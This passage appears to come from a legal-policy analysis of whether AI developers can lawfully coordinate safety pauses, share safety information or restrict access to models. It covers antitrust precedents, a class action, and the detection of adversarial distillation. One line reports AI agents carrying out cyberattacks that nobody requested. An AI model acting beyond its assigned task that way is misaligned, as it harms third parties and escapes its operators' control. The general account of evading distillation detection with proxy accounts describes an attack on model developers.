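In the hypothetical pathogen case, B and C now know that their new models have the same dangerous ability as A's, and each company must decide what to do. If only one holds its model back, it loses customers, and the public gains little because the other two models still go on sale. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's research institute as saying that, across the field, a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking every lab to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would.

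Companies could solve this problem by promising each other to wait. But such a promise is also an agreement not to compete for a while, so a coordinated delay carries much greater legal risk than the warning that led to it.

### Delay as a restriction of output

Under antitrust law, competitors restrict output when they agree to make a product worse or to delay a better one, even if they sell just as many units. If A, B and C hold their new models for 60 days, sales may not fall, because customers can still subscribe to the old ones, but those customers lose two months of a better product.

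Felstead explains why a court might condemn an agreement to delay or limit a model per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court grouped agreements to limit output with price-fixing, as conduct that courts ordinarily condemn without hearing the defendants' reasons. The companies need not have mentioned prices. In 1965, a federal appeals court ruled against pasta makers who had agreed, during a shortage of durum wheat, to use a blend that was only half durum. They had not set a price for pasta, but their agreement to buy less durum had held down its price. There is also a practical argument for a strict rule, since almost any cartel can describe its product as dangerous and judges are poorly placed to decide which of these claims are sincere.

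The companies would first answer with the same 1984 decision. The college sports association had limited how many football games its members could sell to television, but the Court still applied the rule of reason, because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors agree on some things. The association lost even under that rule. In *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007), the Court added that the per se rule is for restraints judges know well enough to predict that they are almost always harmful. No American court has yet judged an agreement to pause an AI model.

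The companies could also argue that the hold is "ancillary", meaning that it serves a larger, legitimate collaboration. The federal appeals court that covers California and other western states applied this idea in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021). Two staffing agencies worked together to supply hospitals with travelling nurses, and one had promised not to recruit the other's staff. The court applied the rule of reason because the promise was reasonably necessary to the collaboration. A, B and C could make a similar argument if they were testing each other's models and agreed not to release them until the tests were finished. The argument would be much weaker if the hold was the whole agreement, because there would be no larger collaboration for it to serve.

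The three companies could win the argument about the test and still lose the case. The Mercatus Center, a pro-market research center at George Mason University, told the antitrust agencies in 2026 that they should judge a collaboration by its likely effect on consumers, not its form. But Mercatus's list of harmful effects includes restricting output and suppressing innovation, and a plaintiff would accuse the companies of both.

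### Professional Engineers and the safety defense

Under the rule of reason, the companies would have to justify the hold, and their real reason is safety. The main obstacle to that defense is the 1978 decision in *Professional Engineers*. The society in that case had about 69,000 members, who designed bridges, factories and other structures. Its code of ethics barred them from quoting a price until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients chose on reputation and then negotiated the fee. If the talks failed, a client could start again with another engineer, but could never compare two prices.

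Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, explained that the Sherman Act rests on a judgment by Congress that competition improves quality and safety as well as price, and that courts may not reopen that judgment one industry at a time. He therefore did not consider whether competitive bidding really led to dangerous buildings, as the society claimed. He also rejected an exception for dangerous goods. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people if companies make them badly, so such an exception "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believes competition is too dangerous has to ask Congress for an exception.

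AI developers could distinguish their case better by the scale of the possible harm than by who gets hurt. Stevens assumed that buyers weigh safety when they choose, and a person who dies in an epidemic never chose an AI model. But the people who drive over a bridge did not choose its engineer either, and the Court still refused the defense. Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more charitably because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. He also points out that a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled that way.

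The decision left room for some restrictions. Stevens noted that courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to product safety if they did not harm competition and served mainly to protect the public or to protect the seller from liability. He cited a maker of professional hair products that stopped its distributors from selling them to the general public. That company was controlling its own product, which differs from three competitors holding back theirs. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but did not want to rule out every professional rule that restricts competition somewhat.

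### What later cases allow

The Supreme Court has since repeated the main point. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers and argued that insurers would misread them and refuse to cover necessary treatment. The Court rejected this as another claim that customers would choose badly if they had more information. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), it again refused to accept an important social goal as an excuse for a restraint.

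Other decisions have considered arguments similar to safety arguments. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the lower court should have examined the association's limits on dentists' advertising more closely, because patients cannot easily judge dental work and misleading advertisements might distort their choices. Buyers of AI models cannot easily judge a model's hidden weaknesses either. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court considered an agreement among leading universities to give financial aid only to students who needed it. The court sent the case back for a fuller inquiry, partly because the agreement might have let more poor students attend. Both cases help a defendant who can describe an agreement's social benefit as a benefit to customers. AI companies could do this more easily for a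 rule that makes chatbots more reliable than for one that prevents a pandemic.

Courts have treated safety standards more leniently than agreements to delay a product. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer complained that a trade association had taken too long to certify its new oil-well part. The manufacturer lost because the association had not stopped anyone from buying the part without a certificate. But the Supreme Court let a claim go ahead in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), where a manufacturer alleged that gas companies refused to supply gas to anyone who used its uncertified burner.

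Judging by these cases, A, B and C would probably face less antitrust risk if they published a common test of whether a model gives help with pathogens and left each company to decide what to do with the result. Even if they all promised not to release a model that fails, they could still compete to pass first, and a company with good safeguards might not be delayed at all. A fixed 60-day hold removes the incentive to pass first, because a company that solves the problem on day 10 waits as long as the others.

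### Two disputes over car emissions

The Justice Department has twice looked into carmakers' joint conduct on pollution. In January 1969, it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The companies had pooled their research on pollution controls since the 1950s and shared the patents without royalties. According to the department, they had also agreed not to compete over the technology and to install new devices only on dates they all accepted. It alleged that in early 1964 they agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. Then California approved devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers found they could fit controls to their 1966 models after all.

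The companies settled in September 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls. It also restricted their exchange of confidential technical information and their joint statements to regulators about emissions standards. The European Commission brought a related case against German carmakers and fined two of them in 2021.

Both sides of the argument about AI can cite the smog case. It shows that the government treats an agreement on when to introduce a technology as a restraint, even if the companies describe it as joint research for the public good. But the carmakers allegedly delayed a safeguard, which differs from A, B and C delaying a hazardous model. The department's accusation would more closely fit three developers who agreed that none would introduce a stronger safeguard before the others were ready.

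The second dispute began in July 2019, when BMW, Ford, Honda and Volkswagen accepted emissions terms from California that were stricter than the federal rules the Trump administration was planning. The Justice Department opened an inquiry the next month into whether the four had made an unlawful agreement with each other. The companies' best defense was that each had settled separately with a regulator and had no agreement with the others. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action.

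John Elias, a lawyer in the department, later told Congress that its antitrust leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president attacked the California deal on Twitter. Makan Delrahim, who led the antitrust division, had defended the division's work by arguing that popular goals do not excuse collusion. Similarly, if AI developers settle safety terms with one government, another government that dislikes the terms may open an investigation, which costs money and takes up attention even if it finds nothing.

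### How the design of a pause changes the risk

Felstead applies antitrust law to a scheme proposed by AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails stops work on it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Developers resume work once their models meet a defined safety threshold.

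If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk, but each has little reason to expect the others to stop. A formal agreement to pause binds everyone but invites per se treatment. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, although one company's failed test would still take another company's product off the market. The auditor would also be a hub, and a plaintiff would look for evidence that each developer signed only because the others did.

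Competitors will trust an agreement to pause if it sets out what triggers the pause, how they can check on each other and what happens to a company that cheats. Those same details would give an antitrust plaintiff very clear proof that the companies had an agreement and what it required. A vaguer understanding would be harder to prove, but companies could also abandon it more easily.

Wording also matters in the earlier example of 90 days' government access before release. A, B and C can jointly ask the White House for the longer period, or each can offer it independently. But if they promise each other that none will release a model until CAISI has had it for 90 days, rather than the 30 in Executive Order 14409, a finished model may stay off the market for up to 60 extra days, as under the 60-day hold, but with testing as the reason.

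The reason for a delay does help the companies defend it. If CAISI has said that it needs 90 days to test for pathogen risks, they can argue that the wait is ancillary to the testing. The plaintiff would reply that the companies could have given CAISI an unfinished version earlier and released the final model on time. The companies would then have to explain why tests on the earlier version were not good enough and why each company needed a promise from the others.

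### The proposal of September 2026

These questions became practical on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He did not propose to stop training, but argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

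His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The antitrust problem lies in the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' discussions, but should mediate them or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Conversations probably need a waiver least. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination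 Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing law gives the companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. An agreed limit on the rate of progress carries more antitrust risk because it would restrict the products themselves.

Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said his company would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct.

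*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes others who had reservations or refused. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each lab should take its own steps to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also wanted each company to set its own pace and saw no need for new laws.

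On September 14, Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, identifies this sequence as the core of the case that followed.

### The class action

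On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They claim that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, and seek triple damages and an injunction.

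The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. As Stan reports, they describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They trace the coordination back to July 2026, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew their plan was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent.

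The request for a waiver is weak evidence of an agreement, because a company that asks for permission may not yet have agreed to anything, and the right to petition protects the request itself. Altman's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, but he was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which need not involve a slower pace. Lehane's statement may matter most because it confirms private contact between competitors. The plaintiffs would still need to show that the companies discussed pace, since joint work on testing or security would also fit what he said.

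The alleged harm is that subscribers get less for their money. An example with invented numbers shows how they might calculate it. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and that without the agreement a better model would have arrived two months earlier and pushed the price of the old one down to $17. Each subscriber has overpaid by $3 a month. For 10 million subscribers, the triple damages would be

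3 × ($3 × 2 months × 10 million) = $180 million.

The $17 and the two months are hard to prove. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, when there had been little time for any model to arrive late. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so their request for one depends less on such estimates.

The plaintiffs object to private companies agreeing among themselves on a restraint that Congress has not authorized. Huamani reports that they accept a company's right to slow down alone for safety, to ask Congress or the White House for regulation, and even to ask for an antitrust exemption. According to Stan, they also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their objection closely follows *Professional Engineers*, so proving every danger in Amodei's essay would not answer it.

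As of late September, no class had been certified, and no judge had ruled on whether the complaint alleged enough to proceed. Under *Twombly*, the plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just that executives held similar opinions.

Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These commitments concern how each company supervises itself, so they raise much less antitrust risk than an agreement on the pace of development. The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, but the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

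*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and describes steps Anthropic had taken alone. Neither route requires an agreement with a competitor, so both avoid the problem in the lawsuit.

### When public statements become an agreement

Companies can make an unlawful agreement in public. Under *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema case, competitors need not exchange promises if each knows of a common plan and joins in. But agreeing with an opinion is not the same as committing to a plan. Musk said in three words that Amodei is right, but he didn't say what SpaceXAI will do, or when.

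In 1990, the appeals court whose rulings bind the judge in *Buist* considered a gasoline price case with evidence that oil companies had publicly announced when they were withdrawing discounts to dealers. The court let the case continue and said that an exchange of information is not legal merely because it is public. The announcements could support a finding of conspiracy because they had little apparent purpose except to inform competitors.

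Two airline cases show what else a plaintiff needs. In 2008, the head of AirTran told investors that his airline would probably charge for checked bags if Delta did. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, but the courts eventually ruled for the airlines because the evidence was equally consistent with each airline deciding on its own. In the second case, passengers accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of limiting the number of seats they flew, and relied partly on executives' public praise for "capacity discipline". American settled for $45 million and Southwest for $15 million. In 2023, the judge refused to end the case against Delta and United before trial. The second case is closer to *Buist* because it also concerns public statements about restraining output.

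The FTC can also use section 5 of the FTC Act against a public invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In the OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects (E.g. Through Press Announcements)* (2012), the United States described several such cases, including three that the companies settled. The head of Valassis, which published newspaper advertising inserts, said on a call with investors that the company planned to raise prices, knowing its only competitor would be listening. U-Haul, the truck rental company, said on a similar call that it had raised its rates and would lower them again unless its main competitor followed. Stone Container used press releases, among other means, to promote a cut in production that would support higher prices for cardboard.

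The agencies consider how specific the statement is, whether it has a legitimate purpose, and how concentrated the industry is. The AI industry is concentrated, which counts against the companies. Their statements also concern product development, one of the more sensitive subjects. But Amodei didn't name a date, a model or a rate of progress, so a competitor could not have matched his plan the way U-Haul's competitor could match a price. He also had an obvious reason to publish, since he was asking governments to act and the public to support them.

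An earlier statement from Anthropic's research institute looks more like an invitation. Felstead reports that the institute said the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. U-Haul's offer was also conditional, but Anthropic's statement didn't specify what the pause would cover or how long it would last. If an executive said, "We will hold our next model until March if the others do," the FTC would have a much easier case. Private plaintiffs would still have to prove that someone accepted the offer.

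### Project Glasswing and the companies left out

A company can also limit a model by choosing who may use it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to more than 40 companies that maintain important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, instead of releasing the model. The companies could use it only to find and fix vulnerabilities, and they would share what they learned with each other.

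Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, argues that this arrangement could violate Section 1. Google can use the model to secure its browser while smaller competitors wait. The security company CrowdStrike is a member, but many of its smaller competitors are not, and it is unclear how Anthropic chose the members. Singh warns that a court could treat the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal, which is sometimes illegal per se. She worries that the members' private exchanges could lead them to coordinate their market behavior. She is also skeptical about the danger, because OpenAI once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release and the large-scale harm it predicted never happened.

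The main reply is that Anthropic chose its partners alone. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court has generally let a company decide whom to deal with. A joint refusal requires an agreement between companies, such as Google and Microsoft agreeing with Anthropic to keep a particular competitor out. Even then, the Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) that excluding a competitor from a group is not automatically illegal. It may be automatically illegal, under the per se rule, if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need.

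Singh's argument is strongest on this last point. If no other model could find the same flaws, competitors needed access to Mythos, at least for a few months. But a court could recognize a legitimate purpose in the limits, because attackers could have used the model as easily as defenders. When a member repairs a widely used program, the customers of excluded companies are also safer.

How the members behave therefore matters more than who they are. They would be in a weak position if they used the model to improve their own products or pressed Anthropic to keep competitors out after they had fixed the flaws. Singh suggests the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which could cover how long the exclusive access lasts and what the members may exchange. Executive Order 14409 raises a similar issue with the "trusted partners" that get a model before everyone else.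 An excluded company could sue the developer and its partners, but not the officials who helped choose them.

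## How much antitrust fear holds back sharing

An antitrust exemption would lead AI companies to share more safety information only if antitrust law is stopping them now. Supporters argue that it is, and that company lawyers block harmless exchanges along with risky ones because they cannot tell where the legal danger begins. The best evidence for this concerns distillation, a technique Chinese companies are accused of using to copy the abilities of American models.

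### The testimony of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified under oath to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Representative Vince Fong asked how the United States could keep the world from depending on Chinese models. Meserole said foreign developers used to need 12 to 18 months to match American models and now needed about four to six, and he thought distillation had something to do with it. He said companies could do more to counter distillation, but each held only part of the necessary information. According to the lightly edited transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026), he said antitrust law had made the Forum "fairly conservative" even about discussing ways to identify distillation, and that it had not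 discussed how to counter it.

Meserole was under oath and knew firsthand what the Forum had discussed, so his testimony is good evidence that it had not discussed countermeasures. It is weaker evidence that antitrust concerns were the reason, because large developers fund the Forum and would benefit from lighter antitrust rules. He also spoke only for the Forum, so his testimony does not rule out that two members discussed countermeasures on their own. He said that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum from having such a discussion, but not that the law forbids one.

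In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) requested clear guidance, rather than an exemption, on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The Forum's policy against lobbying may be why he did not ask for a new statute.

### What each company sees of a distillation campaign

Developers often use distillation legitimately, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes cases in which someone covertly copies a model's abilities, often in breach of the developer's terms. They may give the model hard science problems, ask it to explain its reasoning step by step, and train another model on the explanations. They may also ask it to grade answers and explain the grades. Honest customers make both kinds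 of request too, so a single request rarely reveals a campaign, and the developer has to look for suspicious patterns across many requests and accounts.

Each developer sees only its own accounts, and attackers exploit this. In a 2026 memo, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. Suppose a Chinese lab wants three million answers and spreads its requests equally over 30,000 accounts, with 10,000 at each of three American companies. Each account sends only 100 requests, about as many as a keen student might send, so it is hard for any one company to detect the lab's activity.

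The companies would be more likely to notice an attack if they pooled the indicators that the Center for a New American Security listed, such as network origins and hashed prompts. Two companies might find that accounts on the same network had sent both of them the same unusual prompt, which is harder to explain as ordinary use. An attacker could respond by rewording each prompt, because an ordinary hash matches only identical text. The companies would then have to rely more on account details and behavior, the indicators most likely to also describe genuine customers.

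In February 2026, American developers began to publish what they had found. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used unauthorized distillation to improve its models, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). Google also reported distillation attempts, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation. In April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of the practice, but warned against treating it as the only factor in China's progress (Toner, 2026).

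On April 6, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had since begun exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treated the news as a public announcement by the companies, which makes it sound more settled than Bloomberg's account does.

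The April report and Meserole's June testimony can both be true if the companies were cautiously exchanging information to detect distillation but had stopped short of discussing what to do about it. But the report is hard to reconcile with Just Security's claim that American companies are not working together to stop distillation because they fear antitrust law. The companies had at least started working together on detection, with no new guidance or statute to protect them.

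Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also shared more sensitive material than lists of suspicious accounts. The Forum's 2025 agreement covers dangerous capabilities, including those relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged information in every category the agreement covers. They have used it to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. Antitrust concerns did not prevent this sharing, but the Forum first had to set up an agreement, protocols and legal safeguards.

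### Why countermeasures are harder to discuss

Companies can exchange indicators and still make their own decisions, but countermeasures may require joint decisions, such as which accounts to close or how much of a model's reasoning to show customers. If three leading developers agree that each will close any account that one of them flags, a wrongly flagged customer loses all three suppliers at once and could accuse them of a joint refusal to deal. The companies would face less legal risk if each checked the flag against its own records and decided for itself.

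Just Security discusses a more ambitious countermeasure, in which companies first release their strongest models only to trusted partners. This would give Chinese labs fewer chances to distill a new model. A company that limited its releases alone would achieve little if a competitor sold a comparable model to everyone, because the labs could distill that one instead. But if the companies all agree to limit their releases, they restrict output and face much the same legal problem as with a 60-day hold.

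The companies also have a commercial motive, which a plaintiff would surely mention. FDD points out that many of the leading Chinese models are free or cheaper to run than their American competitors. Making distillation harder may protect the public from models without safeguards, but it also protects the American companies' sales from cheaper products. Their lawyers therefore have good reason to treat a discussion of countermeasures differently from a list of fake accounts. Guidance confirming only that companies may exchange such lists would not settle what they can agree to do with them.

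It is also uncertain how much harm the missing discussions have done. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute found that openly downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in 2025, and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. Distillation probably helped narrow the gap, but neither this estimate nor Meserole's shows how much of the lead would have remained if American companies had countered distillation together.

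### What the other evidence is worth

Developers have asked for antitrust clarity for years. In 2023, Anthropic urged federal regulators to issue guidance on the safety coordination that current law permits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that wants the agencies to create a safe harbor, quotes this request in *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. Anthropic is an interested party, but it made the request well before the disputes of 2026, so it did not invent the concern to justify a coordinated slowdown. But Anthropic asked for clarity in general and did not identify any particular exchange that lawyers stopped.

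Employees have been more specific off the record. Just Security reports that those at some leading developers often name their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for the lack of collaboration. This is the most direct evidence for the claim that lawyers hold back researchers, but it is anecdotal and comes from authors with a stake in the outcome. Outsiders can't check how many people said this, or whether their lawyers had other objections too.

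In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, developers' cautious legal teams were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication" among ordinary employees. This was partly contradicted in 2025, when the Forum's members signed their sharing agreement in March and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. But those were formal arrangements between companies, and the prediction was about ordinary employees. According to Just Security, the law is still too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly about a security problem. If so, antitrust fear may slow sharing and confine it to companies with a formal agreement more than it prevents sharing altogether.

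The only official finding dates from 2014 and concerns cybersecurity. The Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share cyber threat information because they "have been counseled" that sharing it with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies disagreed with that advice in their policy statement. Their finding shows that legal advice can discourage sharing even when the enforcers see no problem. It does not show how much less companies shared as a result, or whether AI developers now receive similar advice about test results.

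Together, this evidence makes it likely that antitrust fear holds back some sharing, but none of it shows how much. To measure that, a researcher would need records of exchanges that engineers requested and lawyers refused, including the lawyers' reasons, but companies rarely publish legal advice.

### Other reasons for not sharing

Companies have several other reasons to keep safety information to themselves, and an antitrust exemption would leave most of them in place.

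| Reason | Evidence for it | Would an antitrust exemption remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | O'Brien and colleagues found that developers feared losing intellectual property | No |
| Rivalry | Just Security, which favors an exemption, accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation | No |
| Other legal risks | Meserole asked for clarity about export controls as well as antitrust | Only if it also covered those laws |
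| Fear of government action | The administration restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days because of their capabilities | No |
| Lack of a channel | SpaceXAI, startups and smaller developers are outside the Forum | Partly: they could share more safely, but would still need someone to share with |
| Difficulty of detection | The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common distillation method also has harmless uses | No, though pooled data might help |

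American export rules can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign employee as an export, so a developer that sends a competitor details of a dangerous capability may have to consider whether the competitor has foreign employees. Meserole also wanted agencies to explain when they might have to disclose what companies tell them voluntarily. That concern affects reports to the government more than exchanges between competitors.

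Fear of how the government will respond also holds back sharing. Officials may restrict a model after its developer tells them about a dangerous capability. After the administration's action against Anthropic, another developer might decide to report less, or later, even if Congress removed every antitrust risk.

The government is partly responsible for the lack of channels. In July 2025, the administration proposed a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI companies could exchange information about threats with each other and the government. In February 2026, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to FDD. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies that are not members, starting with other frontier developers. Its willingness to do so under existing law suggests that antitrust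 is not the only reason it has shared with so few companies.

Some critics think the companies exaggerate their antitrust fears because they want an exemption for other purposes. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on development limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Both criticisms target the proposed slowdown and have less force against a request to exchange lists of fraudulent accounts. Still, OpenAI's decision in September to work with competitors without waiting for an exemption shows that antitrust fear doesn't always stop a company that wants to cooperate. The class action that followed within days will have given lawyers for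 OpenAI's competitors a new reason for caution.

Distillation is a useful test case because two of the other explanations for not sharing information are weak. The information mainly describes attackers, so sharing it reveals few trade secrets, and all the American developers lose if Chinese labs copy their models. If they still hesitate to share it, antitrust fear is a plausible reason.

For the same reason, distillation is a poor guide to other safety information. A developer whose tests show that its unreleased model can help design a pathogen may give the results to CAISI but not to a competitor. Antitrust fear could explain that choice, but so could a wish to keep the next product secret. An exemption would remove only the antitrust fear, so the company might share no more than before.

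### The lack of enforcement cases

Just Security and the Competitive Enterprise Institute both argue that companies need more protection, but neither cites a case where an enforcer or a private plaintiff sued over an exchange of safety information alone. The 1969 smog case involved shared technical research, but the government also accused the carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls. The 2026 class action is about the pace of development.

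If there has never been such a case, that would suggest enforcers do not regard these exchanges as a priority, which would fit the agencies' position in 2014. It would not show that companies can share without risk, because cautious lawyers may have stopped the exchanges most likely to provoke a suit. Sharing between AI developers is also recent, and private plaintiffs generally have four years to seek antitrust damages, so a customer could still sue over the first exchanges under the Forum's 2025 agreement.

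A short record without lawsuits also says little about small risks. Suppose companies have made 30 separate exchanges and nobody has sued. If each exchange carried an independent 10 percent chance of a lawsuit, the chance of seeing none would be

0.9^30 ≈ 4 percent,

so a risk that high is unlikely. But if the chance of a lawsuit were 2 percent each time, the chance of seeing none would be

0.98^30 ≈ 55 percent.

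The record therefore could not rule out a 2 percent risk, and a company's lawyer might well refuse an exchange on those odds. Lawfare argues that cautious companies may hold back merely because they think enforcers might act. The lawyer also has reason to refuse because the company would bear the cost of a lawsuit, while much of the benefit of a safety warning would go to competitors and the public.

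## What contracts can and cannot protect

No ordinary contract, whether with an agency such as CAISI or with other developers, can exempt a company from antitrust law when it shares safety information. Customers and state attorneys general can still sue because they have not signed the contract. But a contract can control what the companies share, who sees it and what the recipients may do with it, which makes it harder for anyone to show harm to competition.

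One important exception is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense to antitrust suits if they make a government-approved voluntary agreement. However, the defense comes from the statute rather than the agreement itself, and companies must follow a long procedure to get it.

### Otter Tail and the limits of a government contract

The leading case on government contracts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973). Otter Tail sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, under franchises that ran for 10 to 20 years. When a franchise expired, some towns voted to run their own electricity systems. These towns then had to buy power wholesale and usually needed Otter Tail's lines to bring it in.

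Elbow Lake, Minnesota, and Hankinson, North Dakota, asked the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, for power. The Bureau was willing to supply it if Otter Tail would carry the power over its lines. Otter Tail refused, citing contracts, including one with the Bureau, that barred the use of its lines to supply towns it had previously served. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, while Hankinson gave up and renewed Otter Tail's franchise.

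The Justice Department sued Otter Tail for monopolization, and the company lost by four votes to three on the main issues. The majority agreed with the trial court that the contract terms divided territory and were illegal per se. The Bureau's signature did not make them lawful, because contracting officers have no power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act. A contract with an agency is valid only if the statutes that govern the agency allow it.

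Otter Tail also argued that federal regulation of electricity displaced antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, saying that Congress had chosen to rely mainly on voluntary dealings between power companies, and that courts should hesitate to find immunity when companies act on business judgment rather than under regulatory coercion. CAISI's testing agreements are also voluntary, so the same reasoning would apply.

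Suppose A, B and C, the developers in the hypothetical pathogen case, each signed an agreement with CAISI that none of them would release its model until CAISI had tested all three. A plaintiff could call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and if a court agreed, CAISI's signature would not protect the companies.

An agency also has little power to protect companies from the cost of a lawsuit. CAISI could promise not to report a company to the Justice Department, but the department could still act on what it learned elsewhere. Federal agencies generally cannot promise to pay a company's damages without limit, because they may not commit money that Congress has not provided.

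The companies can do more about the cost themselves. Defendants in antitrust cases sometimes sign judgment-sharing agreements, which divide any damages between them in advance. In the earlier example with invented numbers, C made $5 million of a $40 million overcharge but owed $90 million after A and B had settled cheaply. If the three had agreed to divide the damages by overcharge, and to settle only if the customers dropped the settling company's whole share, C would owe

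($5 million ÷ $40 million) × $120 million = $15 million.

C would then have less reason to settle a case it expected to win. But if the companies signed such an agreement before they began sharing information, a plaintiff might present it as evidence that they expected to break the law.

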